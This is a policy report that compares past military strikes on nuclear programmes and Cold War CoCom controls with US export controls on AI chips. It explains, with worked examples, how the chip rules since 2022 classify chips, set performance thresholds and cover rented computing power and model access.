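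Reiter replies that inspections would probably have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq had not yet solved several weapon-design problems that would have delayed either kind of bomb. After the raid, Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq would have its planned 1,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, by 1993 or 1994.

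*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that both sides were partly right. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical path, but it also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Reiter thinks the weapons effort began earlier and cites an order Saddam gave in December 1979. His source for the order is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist. Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a "professional liar", although some former American officials defended Hamza. Braut-Hegghammer's account is therefore safer on this point.

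The strike delayed Iraq's nuclear program, and Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 before he had a bomb. Without the war that followed, he might have had one by the middle of the decade. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike also depends on how advanced the target's program is. A country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that already knows how to make nuclear fuel can recover faster, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent.

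### Iraq, 2003

Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war found a much larger enrichment effort than American intelligence had suspected. Analysts were therefore determined not to underestimate Saddam Hussein again. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of US intelligence agencies, stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its nuclear programme, and with moderate confidence that it would have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme, and Energy Department specialists doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges.

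UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American-led search teams then established that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The war and the violence that followed killed more than 4,000 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

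President George W. Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out what had gone wrong. It reported in March 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. They had collected little good information, and analysts had filled the gaps by assuming that Iraq was hiding something. The analysts took missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment and, in effect, demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons.

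The tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not questioned before the war. Analysts saw more activity at suspected chemical sites partly because satellites had begun to photograph those sites more often. Later reports repeated earlier judgements without the original doubts, so the case looked stronger by the time it reached more senior officials. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but its mandate did not allow it to examine how policymakers had used those conclusions.

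The failure probably made Bush more cautious. In 2007 Israel asked him to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Bush later wrote that his intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building housed a reactor, but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant for turning the fuel into a bomb. He refused, and Israel bombed the reactor that September. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned the raid.

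### Stuxnet

Sabotage offered a way to slow Iran's enrichment programme without open war. Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010, and journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has acknowledged it. The worm spread through Windows computers until it reached the controllers that ran centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It made the centrifuges spin too fast and, weeks later, far too slowly, while hiding the changes from the operators.

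In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges. It inferred this from IAEA records, which showed Iran replacing centrifuges unusually fast. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that Obama administration officials thought the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Those officials had an interest in the campaign's success, and other experts were sceptical. Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose during 2010. In "Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?" (2013), Ivanka Barzashka argued that the evidence for a serious delay was weak and that the attack might have helped Iran by exposing flaws in its plant.

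The worm also escaped from Natanz and infected about 100,000 computers around the world, which gave other attackers a chance to study it. Diplomacy later removed more centrifuges than sabotage had. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed about 13,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which takes little further work to raise to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer.

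### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

IAEA inspectors had measured the uranium, so by June 2025 nobody seriously disputed that Iran had it. The disagreement was about whether Iran intended to build a weapon. In March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one, but Israel's government maintained that Iran had recently taken steps towards it. Israel attacked on 13 June, and on 22 June American bombers and missiles hit the three main nuclear sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

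President Trump announced that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. Within days the press obtained a preliminary assessment in which the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, with low confidence, that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and a Pentagon spokesman later put the setback at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Some of these estimates are compatible, because a country might need years to replace its large plants but only months to install a few centrifuges in a tunnel. A bomb programme that already has uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs relatively few centrifuges.

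The United States and Israel began a second campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. In June, Iran still had not told the IAEA what had happened to the sites bombed a year earlier or to the uranium stored there (Murphy, *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reports that Grossi, the IAEA's head, believes the stockpiles are still at Iran's nuclear facilities (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). Retrieving the material would probably take weeks or months of work with special machines and protective suits, according to The Jerusalem Post (*How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites*).

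In late October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that he saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged facilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). He remained concerned about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, about 42 kilograms of such material is enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so the stock could supply about ten. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) gives the same number.

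Just before the first strikes, inspectors put the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, but they can no longer confirm where it is. The campaigns appear to have stopped Iran's industrial enrichment for well over a year, longer than the lowest early estimate implied. They have also made it harder to know whether Iran is building a bomb.

### When do states attack nuclear programmes?

Individual cases can mislead because people remember attacks that happened better than those that governments considered and rejected. To correct for this, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compiles every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In one case from the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved an Indian plan to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant, then called it off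 at the last minute.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks and serious plans to attack were more likely when the two countries had fought each other before, when the target was highly autocratic and when their foreign policy interests diverged. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran their analysis with the original data and code and got the same coefficient for past violent conflict (2.845, with a standard error of 1.006). This confirms the calculation, but the evidence is still limited because the strikes in the data come from a handful of conflicts, mostly wars that were already under way.

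More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported in an earlier version of the paper that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. The records from 1963 and 1964 suggest otherwise, since American officials worried a good deal about both. The difference may arise because the study groups serious plans with actual attacks. A government that fears retaliation or condemnation may still draw up a plan but decide not to carry it out.

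Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) also applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They considered an attack less likely than press coverage implied, mainly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. By the time of the attack in June 2025, Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes twice, in April and October 2024, so the attack fits their theory better than their forecast. They also expected a strike to achieve little, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden others and had enough experts to rebuild. The missing uranium supports part of that warning, but Iran has been slower to rebuild than they expected.

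### CoCom and the Soviet Union

The closest precedent for today's chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc and, for much of the period, China. CoCom began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually included Japan and every NATO member except Iceland. It had no treaty, but members agreed on lists of military, nuclear and dual-use goods, and each government issued its own licences. Any member could veto an exception allowing the sale of a listed item.

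Western governments were confident, with good reason, that the Soviet armed forces wanted their technology. In the early 1980s a KGB officer gave France thousands of documents on Soviet efforts to obtain it. In a 1982 assessment, the CIA attributed much of the Soviet progress in microelectronics to a decade of illegal and covert purchases of Western equipment. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of an American VAX computer that a dealer was shipping to the Soviet Union through South Africa.

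The best-known breach involved companies from two allied countries. From 1982 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, supplied a Leningrad shipyard with large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. To obtain export licences, the sellers described the machines as simpler models. An employee of a Japanese trading company exposed the deal in a letter to CoCom at the end of 1985. In 1987 several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol in protest, and a year later Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years.

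US officials argued that the machines had made Soviet submarines much quieter and therefore harder to track. The machines may have helped, but the evidence is not conclusive. The Soviet navy had begun to introduce quieter submarines in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and John Walker, an American spying for the Soviets, had already told them how easily the US Navy could follow the older ones. Norwegian police later found that companies in other CoCom countries had also sold the Soviets advanced machine tools.

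It is even harder to say how much CoCom slowed Soviet computing. Soviet computers fell well behind. IBM announced its System/360 family in 1964, and the first machines in a Soviet series that copied it appeared in 1972, when IBM was already selling its next generation. The controls surely contributed, because Soviet factories wanted Western chipmaking equipment badly enough to smuggle it.

But the Soviet government's decisions also caused much of the lag. Soviet engineers had designed their own capable computers before officials decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's, partly to use its large stock of software. Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying kept the Soviet chip industry behind, because the chips it copied kept improving. Factories also earned rewards for meeting production targets, which discouraged them from stopping to adopt new designs. Nobody can observe how the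 industry would have developed without CoCom, so any figure for CoCom's share of the lag is a guess. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that the controls had also cost the US economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 alone.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members agree on lists of goods to control and share information about sales, but each decides what to license, and none can veto another's exports.

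### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

In AI, as in nuclear technology, supplying a rival can give a country more influence over its programme than bombing it would. France could have stopped a weapons effort at Iraq's Osirak reactor by withholding fuel, if it was willing to lose the business. The Dutch government has similar influence over China because it licenses the servicing of ASML's chipmaking machines there. Iraq's experience also suggests that a country cut off from foreign technology may spend more on a domestic, less visible programme.

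AI chips are harder to control than nuclear material, though. Fissile material is scarce, and weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so governments can ban its sale at little cost to industry. Companies sell millions of AI chips, many of them to civilian buyers. An inspector at Osirak had one reactor to watch, while an inspector of chip exports has to track ordinary-looking boxes through warehouses in dozens of countries. A few thousand missing processors would barely show up in the sales figures. Software is even harder to contain because anyone can copy it.

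Chips go out of date, which helps governments that restrict their export. A smuggled processor loses much of its value once better ones appear, whereas Iran's uranium will be as useful for a bomb in twenty years as it is now. But the same progress also makes the rules go out of date. CoCom repeatedly had to raise its limits for computers as machines it had once treated as strategic came into ordinary office use.

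A nuclear test is also hard to miss, while AI capabilities improve gradually and there is no agreed point at which a rival has acquired advanced AI. Governments therefore have to rely on indirect signs, which can mislead them. In 1964 the CIA was watching for plutonium, but China's first bomb used uranium. An agency that judges China's AI progress by counting its chips could make a similar mistake if Chinese developers learn to train models with fewer chips, rent computing power abroad or distil American models.

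## How do export controls withhold AI capability?

Like CoCom, US AI controls rely on licences and a list of sensitive goods, but the United States writes the list alone and applies much of it to goods made in other countries. BIS administers the controls under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most dual-use goods, software and technology.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai in December 2026. The H200 dates from 2024 and is less powerful than Nvidia's current chips, but developers can still train large models on it.

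The seller starts by classifying the chip. Each type of controlled product has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and the computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The H200 belongs in 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled category. Exporters usually classify their own products, and BIS can penalise them for mistakes.

Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its destination. The regulations sort countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence to send an H200 to China but not to Germany.

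The seller also has to check the buyer against the Entity List and a separate list of military end users. Since November 2023, a sale has needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips are going to Singapore.

The seller then applies to BIS, and officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application. If the agencies disagree, the application goes to a committee that BIS chairs. The Congressional Research Service notes that chairing the committee and the short time allowed for appeals give BIS considerable influence over the outcome.

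Officials judge each application under a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. BIS clarified in 2023 that it could still approve such applications, but the policy effectively barred exports of high-end AI chips to China, according to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide for exporters by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the buyer, the intended use and any safeguards without presuming denial. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, on conditions described below.

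A licence doesn't end the seller's responsibilities. Many of the rules apply to anyone who has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user, and the regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such a use or user is highly probable. A seller therefore can't escape liability by ignoring warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. Typical examples are a customer who declines routine installation and a freight company named as the final destination. BIS added five red flags for advanced chips in 2023 and eight more in 2024. Morgan Lewis warns that a buyer's written assurances may not protect the seller if other evidence suggests they are false. But the Congressional Research Service points out that sellers may have little duty to investigate when a Chinese customer's business is opaque.

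After delivery, US officials may visit the buyer to check that the chips are where they should be. These end-use checks need the host government's cooperation, which China has not always given. In October 2022, BIS said it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevented checks, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. If the obstruction lasts long enough, BIS can add the company to the Entity List.

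Companies that violate US export controls can face civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 the US equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over 56 shipments of chipmaking equipment that reached SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, through a South Korean subsidiary. The equipment was worth about $126 million.

### The rules since 2022

BIS has changed the rules for AI chips repeatedly, often to close a gap that companies had found in the previous version.

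| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and many chipmaking machines going to China |
| October 2023 | New performance limits, and licences for sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches and to many more countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines; 140 more organisations on the Entity List |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights, never enforced |
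| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China |
| May 2026 | Guidance that the 2023 rule on Chinese companies abroad still applies |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for five more countries; end of the AI Diffusion Rule |

BIS issued most of these changes as interim final rules, which can take effect before the public has commented. Companies complained that they had little time to prepare. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

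### Measuring a chip

The main measure of a chip in the rules is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to a running total. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for these multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Bit length is how many bits each number takes up. Chips can often handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers.

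Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2022, can perform about 494.7 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The H200 has the same processing speed but better memory. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, can perform 74 trillion.

H100 and H200: 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

H20: 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

These figures leave out a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some calculations and doubles the speeds that Nvidia often advertises.

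The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to design chips for China that fell outside the export controls. The specifications below are for the main data-centre version of each chip. Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips, and memory bandwidth is how fast it reads from its own memory. Both are in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
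| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,830 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,830 | 900 | 4,800 |

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both processing power equivalent to at least 4,800 TPP and a link speed of at least 600 GB/s. The A100 and H100 met both thresholds. Nvidia slowed their links to 400 GB/s without changing the processors, and could sell the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, to China without a licence. Slower links hinder training because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but skilled engineers can reduce the effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

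BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a licence, which caught both the A800 and the H800. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 fell into the strictest category if its density was at least 5.92. A less strict category began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

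The H20 narrowly avoided both categories. Its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 limit. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), below the 3.2 limit for chips with that TPP.

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's performance by TPP, but it reads from memory faster. Memory speed matters when a chip runs a trained model, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly to generate an answer, and this often takes longer than the calculations. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed, so they understated the H20's capability for this kind of work.

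In April 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The bureau could do this without publishing a new rule because the regulations let it impose licence requirements on individual companies by sending them "is informed" letters. The Trump administration later allowed sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

Export controls are looser for chips that companies do not design or market for data centres. In September 2026 Nvidia released the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics chip for professional workstations that can also do AI work. The Congressional Research Service thinks it may be unclear whether the looser rules apply to this chip.

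### The conditions on the H200

BIS set out the terms for the H200 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is comfortably under both limits. AMD's MI325X only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit of 4,800, and BIS still requires a licence for it, but officials no longer expect to refuse one.

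The exporter must also certify that the chip is already on sale in the United States and that exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and several other countries. The rules against military users still apply. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips to confirm their performance.

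Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, China could receive up to 300,000, or a third of the combined total. The Congressional Research Service describes the limit as half of all such chips produced. That would be far more generous, because it would count chips sold in other countries and let China buy as many as the rest of the world combined.

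The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States before it can send them to China. This route allows the testing and lets the government collect the 25 per cent share of H200 sales that President Trump announced in December 2025. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of such chips, exempting those that stay in the country for most domestic uses. The Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, and a statute bars BIS from charging for licences, so Congress may look into whether the arrangement is legal.

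When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. By May 2026 BIS had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Even with a licence, a Chinese buyer might not receive the chips, because Beijing has its own approval process for importing them.

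### The Entity List and goods made abroad

A listing on the Entity List does not always cut a company off completely, because each entry has its own licensing policy. BIS listed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in 2019 with a presumption of denial, then began to consider licences for older 4G technology a year later. When it listed SMIC, it restricted equipment for making chips at 10 nanometres and below, but judged applications for less advanced production case by case. (The nanometre figure is an industry label for successive generations of chips, and smaller numbers mean newer ones.)

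Companies can also get around the list through firms not on it. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. But about a month later the United States and China reached a trade truce, and in November BIS suspended the new rule in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). In return, China suspended its own new export control regime. BIS has since extended its suspension until 10 January 2027.

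Huawei's 2019 listing did not stop TSMC from making the company's chips in Taiwan, because US controls did not cover most of what TSMC produced. BIS changed this in 2020 by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. A chip made in Taiwan can come under the rule if the factory used American software, technology or equipment to produce it, as almost every advanced chip factory does. TSMC therefore needed a US licence to supply Huawei, even though the chips never entered the United States.

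The foreign direct product rule now has several versions. The Huawei version depends on who the customer is, while one introduced in October 2022 covers advanced AI chips even if the buyer is not on the Entity List. The December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), added versions for chipmaking equipment.

American parts can also bring a foreign product under US export controls. Usually they have to make up more than 10 or 25 per cent of its value, depending on the destination, but in October 2023 BIS reduced the threshold to zero for some advanced lithography machines.

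These rules only work if a factory knows whose chips it is making. Huawei evaded them by using other design companies to order chips from TSMC for its Ascend AI processors. In January 2025 BIS responded by requiring chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless, for example, BIS has approved the designer or a trusted packaging company has confirmed that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrows these exceptions for designers in countries where AI chips need a licence.

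### Chipmaking machines and memory

Besides chips, the October 2022 rule restricted equipment for factories in China that make advanced processors or memory. It also prohibited Americans from helping those factories without a licence, even Americans who worked for a foreign company or installed no American parts. Many US engineers had to stop servicing machines almost immediately.

Some machines, notably those for deep ultraviolet lithography, can make both old and new chips, which makes the boundary difficult to draw. With a technique called multi-patterning, a factory exposes the same layer several times to print finer lines than the machine could in one pass. This is slow and wastes more chips, but it lets a factory produce advanced processors without the extreme ultraviolet machines it cannot buy. The December 2024 rule put new controls on such techniques and on equipment that works for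 several generations of chips. Its strictest provisions apply to only 16 named Chinese organisations. The rule also created a licence exception for less advanced factories, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

US controls on chipmaking machines would be much less effective without similar Dutch and Japanese controls, because companies in those countries could replace American suppliers. American, Dutch and Japanese officials agreed on broadly similar restrictions in early 2023. Japan's licence requirements took effect that July, and the Dutch ones for more advanced deep ultraviolet machines in September.

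The three governments' rules still differed. The Dutch controls did not cover ASML's somewhat older models at first, so Washington used its zero threshold for American parts to require US licences for shipping them to certain Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for them. Washington rewarded such cooperation by exempting countries with similar controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, from much of the December 2024 rule. Japan added more lithography equipment and advanced chips to its control list in 2025.

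The controls still have gaps. Unlike the United States, Japan and the Netherlands generally do not require another licence when a buyer re-exports controlled equipment to a third country. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025. But China's imports of such equipment from all countries rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025, with more coming from countries including Japan and the Netherlands. Some of that equipment is for ordinary chips, which the controls do not cover, and some may come from American companies' factories abroad.

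Export controls also target high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor so that data can travel quickly between the two. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron make nearly all of it. A Chinese company that designed a good AI processor could still struggle to sell it without enough of this memory. The December 2024 rule required licences for memory stacks that carry more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre, which covered all the types then in production. Korean companies need US licences too, because the foreign direct product rule applies.

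But BIS did not apply the memory rule to stacks already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China in early 2025 with memory that Huawei could not legally buy separately. The controls also did not fully block Chinese memory makers. ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's efforts to develop high-bandwidth memory, is not on the Entity List and can still buy some American equipment.

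For years Samsung and SK Hynix had permission to send American equipment to their factories in China without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS ended that arrangement at the end of 2025.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and Chinese companies abroad

By 2024 American officials also worried that Chinese companies could obtain or use chips in other countries. The Biden administration responded by requiring export licenses for advanced chips nearly everywhere. BIS published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

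The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, could buy chips largely without licences. For China, Russia, North Korea and others under arms embargoes, licence applications were presumed to be denied. Every other country, including Switzerland, India and Israel, was in a middle tier, with a limit on how much compute it could import.

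The standard limit for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A company could avoid using up its host country's allowance by having BIS approve its data centres. Companies from the closest partners could get one approval for sites in many countries, while others needed approval for each country and received a separate allowance there. Small buyers were exempt up to 26.9 million TPP a year per customer, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

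The middle tier angered many governments, and chip companies objected to the paperwork and the lost sales. The Trump administration announced two days before the compliance date that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove it for another 18 months.

The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of the 2023 controls, including the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad, from one section of the regulations to another. Because the new rule was not being enforced, exporters asked BIS whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it did. A company in Malaysia with a Chinese parent therefore needed a licence for advanced chips, and had needed one since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). BIS did not require legitimate data centre operators to stop using chips they already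 had, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note in *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

### Rented compute and the November 2026 rule

The May guidance covered sales to Chinese companies abroad but did not stop them from renting chips owned by others. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it repeated that advice in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

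The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of that gap by controlling the chips instead of the rental. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. If a data centre starts providing that much compute to such companies after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS considers applications case by case.

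The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to the affected companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that don't will face restrictions on future exports. Some press reports, including Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), wrongly stated that the rule itself would take effect in 90 days.

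"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Morrison Foerster notes that this total can be at one data centre or spread across several linked ones. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to about 32 million TPP, so a data centre would need a licence to rent a cluster of that size to a Chinese company. A company might still stay under the threshold at each of several unconnected data centres, but training one large model would then be harder.

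The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows each user. ByteDance could rent chips abroad to recommend videos, but the exemption would not cover using them to train a chatbot. Since the same chips can do both, the data centre needs a way to find out what its customer is running.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence for that destination, but the remote-access requirement applies if it rents significant compute to Tencent there.

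BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule came after reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, had given Chinese companies access to restricted Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the government could still change the threshold or the exemptions.

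### Controls on models

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training them had taken more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Ten thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of their theoretical peak would need about 290 days to perform that many. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better methods can produce a more capable model with less compute. The rule exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, because withholding their weights would achieve little if anyone could download something better.

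When BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, it removed the classification for weights and the country tiers but kept the rule's worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The June 2026 order to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a different kind of control because it applied even to people who never received the models' weights. The government issued it after officials had reportedly found possible ways around the models' safeguards. Wiley explains that BIS had traditionally not considered it an export to let foreigners use software on an American server if they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. The order was much broader than that approach. It was also hard to comply with by blocking only foreigners, since an online service may know a customer's email address and location but not their nationality.

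Before the Commerce Department lifted the order, Anthropic promised to tell the government about any malicious activity it detected and to work with officials on protocols for releasing future models. Those promises bind only Anthropic. In the same month, an executive order set up government reviews of the most advanced models, but companies can choose whether to take part.

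## Should a leading state withhold chips from its rival or sell them?

Before 2022, American officials generally let China buy chips that were a couple of generations behind the best American ones, and raised the limits as chips improved. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this "sliding scale" in September 2022, three weeks before the first broad controls on AI chips. He argued in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips because so many other technologies depend on them.

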